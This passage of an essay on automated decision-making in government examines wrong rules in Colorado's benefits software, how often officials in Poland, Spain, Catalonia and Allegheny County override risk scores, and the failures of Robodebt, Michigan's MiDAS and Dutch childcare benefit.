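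Some of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that had no basis in law. Others refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were entitled to it and, contrary to Colorado law, stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems. The system also made errors in applicants' favor, such as giving food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the system asked applicants whether they were "beggars", a word that does not appear in the relevant law.

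Citron attributes many of the hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions in this period to wrong rules. She also reports that the share of food stamp decisions with errors rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5 percent. The rise cannot be attributed to the rules alone, because staff were also learning a new system and probably made mistakes. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so claimants could not easily tell whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact had caused their problem.

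On paper, caseworkers reviewed the computer's recommendations and issued the final decisions. But when programmers were slow to fix a rule, caseworkers had to enter fictitious data to work around it. In a sense they still had effective control, much like the Dutch caseworkers who knew which entry would produce which result. The workaround works only if the caseworker already knows the rule is wrong, and it leaves false information in the file. A newspaper reported the problem for cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct the rule until March 2007.

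Front-line staff also make their own policy, as Lipsky argued, and Citron notes that software might then automate their habits. But a caseworker who misreads the law affects only her own clients, whereas a wrong entry in Colorado's tables affected applicants in all 64 counties. A single correction could also fix the error for all later applicants, which is an advantage if somebody makes it promptly.

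Colorado's difficulties continued long after 2007. Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food stamps, and that a moderately complex application could take a county worker through 80 screens. *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a paper advocating changes to the system, says the system's programming wrongly ended people's Medicaid coverage. It cites a 2023 audit of people refused benefits for not providing information, more than 85 percent of whom had never been told what information the agency needed. A 2026 act of the Colorado General Assembly provides for a redesign that replaces the existing benefits technology.

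### Does it help to add a lawyer?

Legal scholars have usually suggested that agencies prevent such errors by automating only clear laws and by putting lawyers on the development teams. Escher and colleagues tested both suggestions in a 2021 experiment.

In one study, 15 teams each had up to five hours to build a web tool that asked a debtor questions and predicted whether an extract from the United States Bankruptcy Code applied to her. The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, such as child support and debts from certain kinds of fraud. It also includes certain education debts, unless repaying them would cause the debtor "undue hardship". Five teams consisted of one computer scientist, four of two computer scientists, and six of a computer scientist and an upper-level law student. All the teams finished early.

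The extract was a good choice because it mixes clear law with vague law. Courts agree that they must assess each kind of debt separately, but they disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most federal appeals circuits use a strict three-part test, while two allow judges to weigh all the circumstances. The researchers checked the finished tools with invented debtors who had several kinds of debt, and compared the questions about hardship with the courts' two approaches.

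Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped build them. The participants did not notice the errors. Several teams thought that someone guilty of fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist said this did not seem right but was what the text appeared to mean. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students. One computer scientist looked up "dependents" and ended up with tax law, without realising that bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

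These findings weaken the idea that clear law is safe to automate, because the tests with several debts checked a point on which courts agree. They are less informative about what experienced lawyers could do, since only six teams included a legal expert, all six experts were students, and the teams had hours rather than months. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at legal hackathons and non-profit organisations, and warn against applying the results to large commercial projects. However, Colorado had far more time and money and still ended up with hundreds of wrong rules, so a bigger project does not by itself prevent such errors.

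A more practical remedy would be to adapt the researchers' own method. An agency could invent a few hundred claimants, have lawyers work out the right answer for each, and compare those answers with the software's before launch. But Escher and colleagues note that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

### Publishing law as code

France has the same gap between lawyers and programmers. According to *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for law, programmers in French agencies work from a specification in ordinary language and often never go back to the statute. If the specification is wrong, even carefully written code will be wrong. Interviews inside one large French administration suggested that this division of labour was artificial, and the paper recommends involving both professions from the start.

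Catala puts each piece of legal text next to the code that implements it. A programmer and a lawyer work through the text together, the programmer writing the code and the lawyer checking it against the law. This would address a difficulty that Escher and colleagues observed. Their law students treated the software as a black box that turned instructions into a web page, so they could not find mistakes inside it. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, went further and had people with legal training code parts of Australia's Copyright Act themselves.

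The computer scientist Denis Merigoux and colleagues worked on the code that computes French income tax and designed a language called M++. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) explains that M++ follows the structure of the tax law clause by clause. It also lends itself to mathematical proofs that a program is correct. Such a proof can show that the program meets its formal specification, but lawyers still have to decide whether the specification is the right reading of the statute.

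Some reformers want governments to publish executable versions of their laws, an approach called Rules as Code. McBride and Diver, in *COHUBICOL Research Study on Computational Law*, place such technologies on a spectrum by their effect on law, beginning with tools that mark up or help to draft legal documents. A published executable version could save agencies, employers and advice centres from each writing their own. It would also address Citron's complaint that citizens cannot see or debate the rules in government software, at least where a supplier's ownership of the code does not prevent publication.

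Access to the Universal Credit code might well have helped Johnson. Before anyone lost money, an adviser could have entered a year of wages for someone paid on the last day of the month and seen the allowance vanish four times. The adviser would have had to think of trying those dates, but with thousands of people able to run the code, someone probably would have.

The main objection is that executable code fixes one interpretation of the law. Escher and colleagues cite critics who believe that any translation into code does harm because it displaces the openness of legal language. Johnson's case partly supports this view. Two courts read "based on" differently, and an official program would have had to follow one reading, almost certainly the department's. A claimant who argued for the other reading would then have been arguing against the government's published version of the law.

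Code can represent a disagreement that its authors know about. A bankruptcy tool could ask where the debtor lives and apply the local courts' test for undue hardship, although a judge would still have to decide whether her circumstances met it. But code cannot include an argument that nobody has made yet. In Johnson's case, the lower court adopted an interpretation that was not in the original claims and that the judges had raised themselves at the hearing.

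Much therefore depends on the legal status of the published code. If the statute prevails whenever it conflicts with the code, the code is only the agency's stated reading of the law, and a court can reject it. That seems reasonable for rules that are mostly arithmetic. But it may protect people less than it appears to, because Citron found that officials who hear appeals tend to presume that the computer is right.

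Language models raise the same question. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues describe understaffed American state agencies experimenting with AI in benefits administration. One agency claims that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. Such claims need independent testing, because the teams in the bankruptcy experiment were confident in tools that gave wrong advice.

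If a model drafts code, a lawyer and a programmer can check the draft against the statute before anyone uses it, but if the model applies rules it has learned itself, there may be no decision table to read or correct. Citron could count Colorado's mistakes because programmers had written the rules down and recorded each correction. To find wrong rules in a model that has learned its own, an agency would have to test it with invented claimants, and it would find only the errors those claimants happened to trigger.

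## How often do officials overrule the software?

Colorado's caseworkers had the formal power to reject the computer's recommendations. Officials in Poland, Spain and Catalonia have had similar powers over software that profiles the unemployed or assesses the risk of violence, but have departed from its results in only about 1 to 5 percent of cases. At a child-welfare hotline in the United States, by contrast, staff rejected about a third of the software's strongest recommendations. Whether the hotline staff had more control depends on which recommendations they rejected.

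### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and each item of data counted for between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what kinds of help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2 percent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 percent in profile II and 33 percent in profile III.

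The tool was originally advisory, and clerks could refuse the profile it produced. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a group that investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics suggesting that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Most clerks lacked time to consider a decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned it. The labour ministry also wanted job centres to make more standardised decisions, and a clerk who often disagreed with the computer would have worked against that aim.

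There is reason to doubt that the clerks agreed so often because the profiles were good. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?", 2021), a Polish statistical review, concludes that the tool did not meet basic standards for data quality or for the choice and use of its statistical model. The review does not show how many people were put in the wrong profile. The tool was supposed to measure an unemployed person's "potential", and it is not obvious what evidence a clerk could have used to show that its result was wrong.

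### Domestic violence in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to identify women likely to suffer repeated domestic violence. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), an officer asks the victim questions and enters her answers, and the program rates her risk from none to extreme. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that used reverse engineering, describes the calculation as a sum of the answers with weights fixed in advance.

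The police protection a woman gets depends on her rating. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time. At the extreme level, they protect her 24 hours a day, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

Officers can raise the rating by hand if they think the danger is greater. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95 percent of cases. The BBC cites the same study, and Eticas gives the same percentage, so the figure is less well established than its repetition suggests. It is also more than ten years old.

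Accepting a rating that is too low can be fatal. In Madrid in 2022, VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). Her husband spent that night in custody, was freed the next day, and killed her seven weeks later. The officers who accepted the rating had spoken to her, but nobody can know whether an officer working without a score would have seen the danger.

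Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes interior ministry figures showing that about 8 percent of other women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 percent of those at "low" risk reported further harm. This does not necessarily make the ratings wrong, because the low-risk group may still be safer than the groups rated above it. But to improve on the software, an officer has to work out which women in the group are in danger, and the score does not distinguish between them.

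The Star also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, so the low rate of overrides does not prove that women would be safer without the program. The Spanish government still announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, after officials faced questions about how well it worked.

### Catalan prisons

Catalonia introduced RisCanvi in 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, harm themselves, be violent in prison or break the conditions of their release. Staff reassess each prisoner every six months. A short version uses ten items and rates risk as low or high, while a longer one uses 43 and can also rate it as medium. The results inform decisions about temporary leave, parole and transfers between prisons.

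There is no published count of overrides, only two estimates from Jordi Camps, who runs the prison service's rehabilitation work. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes about a hundred "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Camps said that their decision matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". *RisCanvi*, a later article in the newspaper El País (Pascual, 2021), reports him saying that professionals change the rating in only 1 percent of cases. The estimates are compatible, but neither can be checked.

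Prison staff were agreeing with a tool that made many mistakes. AlgorithmWatch cites an outside researcher who reanalysed official figures from 2014 and found that more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong. The researcher said other widely used risk tools were not much better. Predictions of reoffending tend to include many false alarms when most prisoners do not reoffend.

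A more recent audit, Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), drew on 220,672 assessments of 44,605 prisoners. Its results for breaches of sentence, such as not returning from leave, show how little agreement can mean. Breaches followed only 0.58 percent of assessments, so an official who rated every prisoner as low risk would be right more than 99 percent of the time without identifying a single breach. All the alarms that RisCanvi's short version raised about breaches were false, and it missed every prisoner who went on to commit one. Dribia also found that the live software used a cut-off of 0.97 for this rating, whereas the documentation gave 3.20, so staff who consulted the documentation would have misunderstood what a high rating meant.

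An override rate also leaves out prisoners who have no rating to override. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners took part in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired.

Some evidence suggests that the rating changes what officials think. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied the tool, says that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter without the software, they would be unlikely to agree with it in 95 to 99 percent of cases unless it influenced them. That influence may be good. Camps told Pascual that one reason for building RisCanvi was to identify low-risk prisoners to whom staff were not granting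 leave.

### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. After each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, the worker also saw a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimated the risk that the child would later be placed outside the home, and another estimated the risk of a further call about the child. The software scored every child in the case on both risks and displayed the highest number. If any child scored 18 or more for placement, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory". The worker could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

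In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a software fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero when the true figure was higher, so part of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. The researchers later recalculated the scores workers should have seen. These were usually the same as the scores shown or close to them, but sometimes the difference was large.

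The study covered decisions on 11,802 referrals until December 2017, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation. The tool clearly affected decisions. Workers still investigated about 45 percent of cases, but their choices matched the scores more closely. Among cases that a correct calculation would have labeled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

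However, the workers investigated only 66 percent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those where the label was a mistake. So they rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels and fewer than 34 percent of the correct ones, a real but not large difference. Not every investigation under a mistaken label was a bad decision, since a case can merit a visit without scoring 18.

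Workers were better at noticing when the score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified; after visiting, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent in the second. When the displayed score was too high, workers behaved much as they did with correct scores, except at the very top of the scale.

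De-Arteaga and colleagues think it probably helped that the workers could look at the county's own records, which still contained the history missing from the calculation, and that they had learned to judge calls before the score existed. Workers who have the score from the start may never develop that skill, but the study could not test this.

The fault was also unusually easy to catch, because the software had miscalculated its own score and the right information was available in another system. If the model had been flawed, for instance because it gave too much weight to a family's past use of public services, officials could not have discovered this from the records. The study shows that trained officials can compensate for bad data, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can do so for a bad model.

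The table compares the four systems.

| Decision | Period and basis | How often officials departed from the software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of an unemployed person, Poland | Early statistics on a tool in use from 2014 to 2019 | Just under 1% | AlgorithmWatch |
| Risk of repeated domestic violence, Spain | A 2014 study | 5% | AlgorithmWatch, BBC |
| Prisoner's risk rating, Catalonia | An official's estimates, the later from 2021 | 1% to 5% | AlgorithmWatch, Pascual |
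| Investigation of a call about a child, Allegheny County | August 2016 to December 2017, within a study of 11,802 referrals | 34% of cases labelled mandatory | De-Arteaga and colleagues |

The Allegheny figure covers only the cases in which the software most strongly recommended an investigation. The other three figures cover all results, including many routine ones that nobody had reason to question, so part of the gap comes from which cases the researchers and officials counted.

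### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose software gives 10,000 yes/no answers about who qualifies for a benefit, and 400 are wrong. Two offices review the same answers. Office A overrides 100, all of them wrong. Office B overrides 1,000, of which 100 are wrong and 900 are right.

| | No overrides | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 100 | 100 |
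| Right answers made wrong | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Wrong answers remaining | 400 | 300 | 1,200 |

Office B overrides the software ten times as often as Office A and looks much more independent, but it ends up with three times as many errors as if its officials had accepted everything. Both offices found a quarter of the software's mistakes, but Office B also made 900 of its own.

When the software gives yes/no answers, overriding it reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides replace a wrong answer. The Polish clerks overrode the software about as often as Office A did, but the rate alone does not show whether they chose which answers to override as well as Office A did.

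Counting errors in this way treats them all as equally serious, which is often unreasonable. If Spanish officers raised the rating of ten women, two of whom would otherwise have been attacked again, eight of the ten overrides would be unnecessary. Those eight would take up police time, but most people would accept that to protect the other two women. An agency can't say whether its officials override too much or too little until it decides how many unnecessary overrides it will accept for each serious mistake avoided.

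Judging overrides also requires knowing which of the software's answers were wrong, which may never be possible for a prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues could compare good and bad overrides only because the fault gave them a second score for each case.

### Why officials go along with the software

Automation bias includes both following a wrong recommendation and failing to notice a problem because the software did not flag it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen software make a mistake stop trusting it even when it is still more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues review experiments in which people overrode highly reliable predictions, and others in which they knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result.

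In their review, the evidence for automation bias comes mostly from studies of tasks with a fact to discover, such as flying an aircraft or diagnosing an illness. The evidence for aversion comes mostly from studies of forecasts, such as how a student will perform or whether a defendant will appear in court. The figures from Spain and Catalonia suggest that officials reject risk scores too rarely, even though these scores are forecasts and the review's pattern would lead one to expect too many rejections. Something in the workplace, and not only in the official's mind, therefore probably discourages overrides.

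Lack of time is the simplest explanation. Accepting a result may take one click, but rejecting it means reading the file and perhaps interviewing the person again. If a clerk doubts six results a day and each would take twenty minutes to examine, checking them all takes two hours. The Polish clerks mostly did not have that time. Time pressure and complex tasks also make people rely more on software in the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review.

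Agencies often discourage overrides further by requiring approval only when an official departs from the software. Hotline workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's agreement to reject a mandatory label, but not to follow it. An official who accepts a wrong result has followed procedure, while one who mistakenly overrides a result has a personal decision on record, perhaps with a supervisor's name beside it. The Polish clerks' fear of repercussions makes sense under those conditions, even if they all wanted the right result.

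Martínez Cristóbal also concludes, from laws, technical evaluations and official documents on VioGén and RisCanvi, that automation bias and pressure to be cautious lead professionals to set their own judgement aside. But a police officer worried about blame also has good reason to overrule the software and raise a woman's rating, since nobody is likely to criticise him for protecting her too well. Officers seldom did so, perhaps because of limited resources. In the police unit that the BBC visited, officers dealt with an average of ten reports of gender violence a day, and nine or ten women a month received an extreme rating. Each of those women needs protection around the clock, so a unit cannot raise many ratings without running out of officers.

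Officials may also lack the information to disagree. The psychologist in charge of VioGén declined to give AlgorithmWatch the program's exact formula. An officer who does not know how the program weighs threats against factors such as money problems cannot tell whether its result already reflects what worries him. Allegheny's workers got no explanation of the score either, but they could look at the underlying records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation on the screen might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the records themselves.

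### Dutch inspectors

A Dutch survey looked at how an approval rule affects officials. In 2018 the Netherlands Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority began introducing a system called INSPECT. Inspectors of restaurants, slaughterhouses and farms entered what they saw, and the system generated a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

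For *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) sent a questionnaire that autumn to all 1,153 inspectors who made such visits. They received 549 complete responses, 82 of them from inspectors who used INSPECT. They measured how much freedom inspectors felt they had by asking whether working with the authority's intervention policy felt like a harness in which they could not easily move.

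Inspectors who used INSPECT felt somewhat less free than those who did not. The correlation that de Boer and Raaphorst report implies a gap of about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale, before they adjusted for how strictly inspectors follow rules in general. After that adjustment, the effect was small and significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Users also reported a slightly more legalistic style, with more attention to rules and sanctions. They did not differ clearly from other inspectors in how much they explained rules or considered a business's circumstances.

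De Boer and Raaphorst expected the loss of freedom to explain the stricter style, but found no sign that it did. The system's fields may have made inspectors more rule-bound by drawing their attention to rules, without making them feel constrained. If so, asking officials whether they feel in control is a poor way to find out whether software has changed their decisions.

The survey is inconclusive because it compared users with non-users only once, when the system was new, and did not record how often inspectors asked permission to depart from a verdict. Long-term follow-up was not possible either, because the minister stopped INSPECT's development in April 2019 over its cost and poor project management.

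### Following the advice that fits

Officials may also accept the software's advice when it confirms what they already believe and reject it when it does not, which researchers call selective adherence. This can do harm even if the software is accurate and the overall override rate looks acceptable, because the overrides are then concentrated on particular groups of people.

Pascual quotes the algorithm-ethics specialist Lorena Jaume-Palasí, who says some people hide behind an algorithm when it suits them and dismiss it when it conflicts with their prejudices. Studies of American courts give this some support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Albright (2019) on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant. The judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the scores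 more closely, so two defendants with the same score could fare differently depending on where they lived.

Another study they cite examined sentencing in Maryland, where people had made mistakes in calculating the recommended sentences. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly high. Workers in Allegheny County showed the opposite pattern, catching more of the scores that were too low.

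The Allegheny study did not find that overrides worsened racial disparities. After the tool was introduced, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have been labelled mandatory, investigation rates rose for both groups and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. Selective adherence is evidently not inevitable, but an agency that records only its total number of overrides could not detect it.

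A decision to overrule the software can look like good judgement or like prejudice. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped create RisCanvi, told AlgorithmWatch that staff would not assess an illiterate Afghan prisoner and an Afghan engineer in the same way, whatever the tool's result. He presented this as a protection against bias. Education may well affect how someone copes after prison, but an official could also easily penalise a prisoner for being poor while believing he was correcting the tool.

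### Changing the answers instead of the result

Officials can sometimes get a different result without overriding the software. Colorado's caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around rules they knew were wrong. Less obviously, officials can choose, from several defensible answers, the one that gives the result they want.

A single answer can change a prisoner's RisCanvi rating. According to Dribia's audit, the short version's score for violence inside prison starts at minus 3 for a convicted prisoner. A history of violence, problems with conduct in prison, and problems with drugs or alcohol each add 3 points, and a lack of money adds 2. The cut-off for a high rating is 5.

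A convicted prisoner with a history of violence and no money scores 2 (minus 3 plus 3 plus 2), so the tool rates him as low risk. If he has also had several arguments with guards, a member of staff must decide whether they amount to a conduct problem. If she decides that they do, his score rises to 5 and reaches the cut-off. Otherwise it stays at 2. She could honestly decide either way. In both cases the computer will record that she accepted its rating, although her judgement determined that rating.

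Other tools also leave officials some discretion. The Basque police use their own questionnaire to assess domestic violence, and AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* explains that officers must decide whether a man is very jealous. In Poland, the points came from an interview with a clerk, who could presumably have influenced the profile if they understood the scoring. HIIG reports that the unemployed themselves looked for ways to game the system, since it was difficult to change a profile once they had it.

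Very low override rates may therefore understate how much discretion officials still have, as Jorna and Wagenaar argued about Dutch agencies. This discretion helps a claimant whose caseworker knows how to get a fair result out of a crude form, but it makes the decision harder to check later, because the file contains the answer without the reason for choosing it. Dribia also found that RisCanvi is not fully connected to the prison service's other data, so it cannot automatically verify the evidence that staff enter.

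There seems to be no reliable count of how often officials adjust their answers on purpose. They have good reason to keep quiet about it, and in the data a deliberate adjustment looks the same as an honest judgement in a borderline case.

### When officials cannot overrule the result

Some systems do not let officials override them at all. Universal Credit caseworkers could not change how the system counted wages that Danielle Johnson was paid early, and the clerks who processed Dutch traffic fines could not change the amount. In both cases, the government chose a simple rule for everyone over officials' judgment of what was fair.

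There is a respectable argument for banning overrides. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people working with software often decide no better than people working alone, and that some researchers have therefore called for full automation. Office B would certainly have done better if its officials had been unable to overrule the software. In Kentucky, a ban would have stopped judges from treating Black and white defendants with the same score differently, although it would not have removed any bias in the score.

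Other systems limit officials' power to overrule the software instead of abolishing it. In VioGén, as AlgorithmWatch and Eticas describe it, officers can raise a woman's risk rating but not lower it. This makes sense where a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary patrol. The Allegheny evidence suggests that raising ratings is also the kind of correction officials make best. However, ratings that are too high stay in place and occupy officers whom other women may need.

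The fault in Allegheny County shows the risk of letting the score alone decide which families to investigate. For every child whose history the calculation lost, the decision would have rested on a score that was too low. Hotline workers could still have seen the missing history in the county's records, but they could only have reported the problem and waited for a repair. How long they waited would have depended on who maintained the software. When Dribia examined RisCanvi, it found that the code had no documentation and that any change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

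## What happened when the software was wrong?

Workers on Allegheny County's hotline could discount a faulty score because the county's records still held the history missing from it. In four much larger failures, officials left it to the people affected to show that the software was wrong. Australia claimed money back from people who had received benefits, under a scheme called Robodebt. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse unemployed people of fraud. The Dutch tax authority ordered parents to repay childcare benefit, and the British Post Office prosecuted branch managers over shortfalls in its accounts system, Horizon.

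Failures like these have three common explanations, which can overlap: officials could not control the system, they could have controlled it but chose not to, or their leaders used it to carry out a policy they wanted. If leaders got their policy or left a known fault alone, the organisation had not lost control of its software, whatever had happened to the clerk or the claimant.

### Robodebt

Australians on working-age benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had annual totals from employers. The Department of Human Services had compared the two for years. When they did not match, its staff could ask for payslips or contact the employer before deciding whether the person owed anything. From 2015 the department shifted the work of checking, in stages, to the people who had received the money. Software found the mismatch and the person got a letter. If they could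 not show what they had earned in each fortnight, the department divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

A woman might earn nothing during 13 fortnights on benefit, then find a job and earn A$2,000 in each of the next 13, when she no longer claims. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so income averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. In this example, benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

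| | Each fortnight on benefit | Each fortnight off benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | $0 | None to reduce |
| Reduction after averaging | $450 | None to reduce |

She received exactly what the law allowed, but she now appears to owe $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850.

Averaging can give the right answer. If she had claimed all year and earned $600 and $1,400 in alternate fortnights, the correct reductions would be $250 and $650, a total of $900 for each pair, which is also what averaging gives. Errors arise when earnings in some fortnights fall below the $100 threshold, when they are so high that no benefit is left to lose, or when the person was not claiming at all. The method can also understate a real debt. Someone who hid earnings of $2,000 a fortnight while on benefit, and earned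 nothing afterwards, would have the same annual income as her and so get the same bill of $5,850, although the true overpayment could be as much as $12,350.

The social policy professor Peter Whiteford examined the method for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. He explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method effectively assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, but he says in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time the department couldn't possibly have done it.

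Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging would be unlawful. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Claimants also won appeals, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the department could accept defeat in one case and use the same method in the next.

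In November 2019, after the scheme had run for about four and a half years, the government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income. It conceded a test case in the Federal Court shortly afterwards. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, claimed from more than 400,000 people. The government refunded what people had paid and cancelled what they still owed. A class action brought another $112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

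Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the commission, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* traces the scheme to a proposal that the department developed and the Minister for Social Services put forward as a budget measure. Holmes found remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and criticised how far public servants had gone to please ministers who wanted savings. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, rejected her finding that he had allowed cabinet to be misled.

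### MiDAS

Michigan's software decided not only that people owed money, as Robodebt did, but also that they had been dishonest. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases by itself in October 2013. It compared claims with other records, such as employers' wage reports. When they conflicted, it sent the claimant questions, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer, it could find fraud anyway. State law allowed a penalty of four times the money at issue, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a $5,000 bill, before interest.

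InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the system reviewed six years of earlier claims, back to 2007. The state later admitted that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

The best-known figure about MiDAS is its 93 percent error rate, which is the share of fraud findings made by software alone that the state withdrew on review. It does not cover the system's routine decisions to pay. Some people whose fraud findings were withdrawn may still have owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

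Fraud findings were also often wrong when staff had played some part in them. In 2017 the state was reviewing about 28,000 such findings from the same period. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reversed about 47.5 percent of those reviewed so far that year. These were different cases from the ones the software decided alone, so the gap between 93 and 47.5 percent does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. But a reversal rate of nearly half suggests that a human check would not have solved the problem. The staff were probably working with the same unanswered questions and the same doubtful idea of what counted as fraud.

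The agency had a financial motive for buying MiDAS. The University of Michigan (2024) describes a state short of money, with unemployment that had peaked at 15.3 percent and $3 billion in spending cuts between 2009 and 2011. The agency itself owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Catching fraud could bring in money, and automating the work could reduce the staff needed. This does not show that anyone wanted false accusations.

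The automatic fraud findings ended in August 2015, after 23 months, while claimants and their lawyers were taking the state to court. Managers therefore had the power to stop them, but undoing the harm took much longer. According to the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people had been accused, some of whom had already lost wages or tax refunds. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* reports a statement by Democratic legislators that some families had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

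The state repaid about $20.8 million but fought the claim for damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the claimants were entitled to compensation (Michigan Public, 2022), and the state settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, almost nine years after the false findings first reached the courts. Only people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, and the lawyers listed about 8,100 of them. An equal split would give each person about $2,470 before legal fees. Four out of five of the people accused got no share of the settlement. The contractors behind the software separately paid $180,000 to four claimants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

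Michigan never held an inquiry comparable to Australia's. Courts decided whether claimants could seek damages, and the agency counted the mistakes in its reviews, but neither established in the same detail who knew what and when.

### Dutch childcare benefit

Software did less of the damage in the Netherlands than many accounts suggest. The Dutch tax authority's benefits office paid childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and corrected the amount afterwards. From 2013 it used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but did not learn why they had scored highly. For part of that time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

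But officials also chose targets without the model. After a widely reported benefit fraud involving Bulgarian nationals, the authority formed a team in 2013 that pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. In one case in 2014, it stopped payments to about 300 families.

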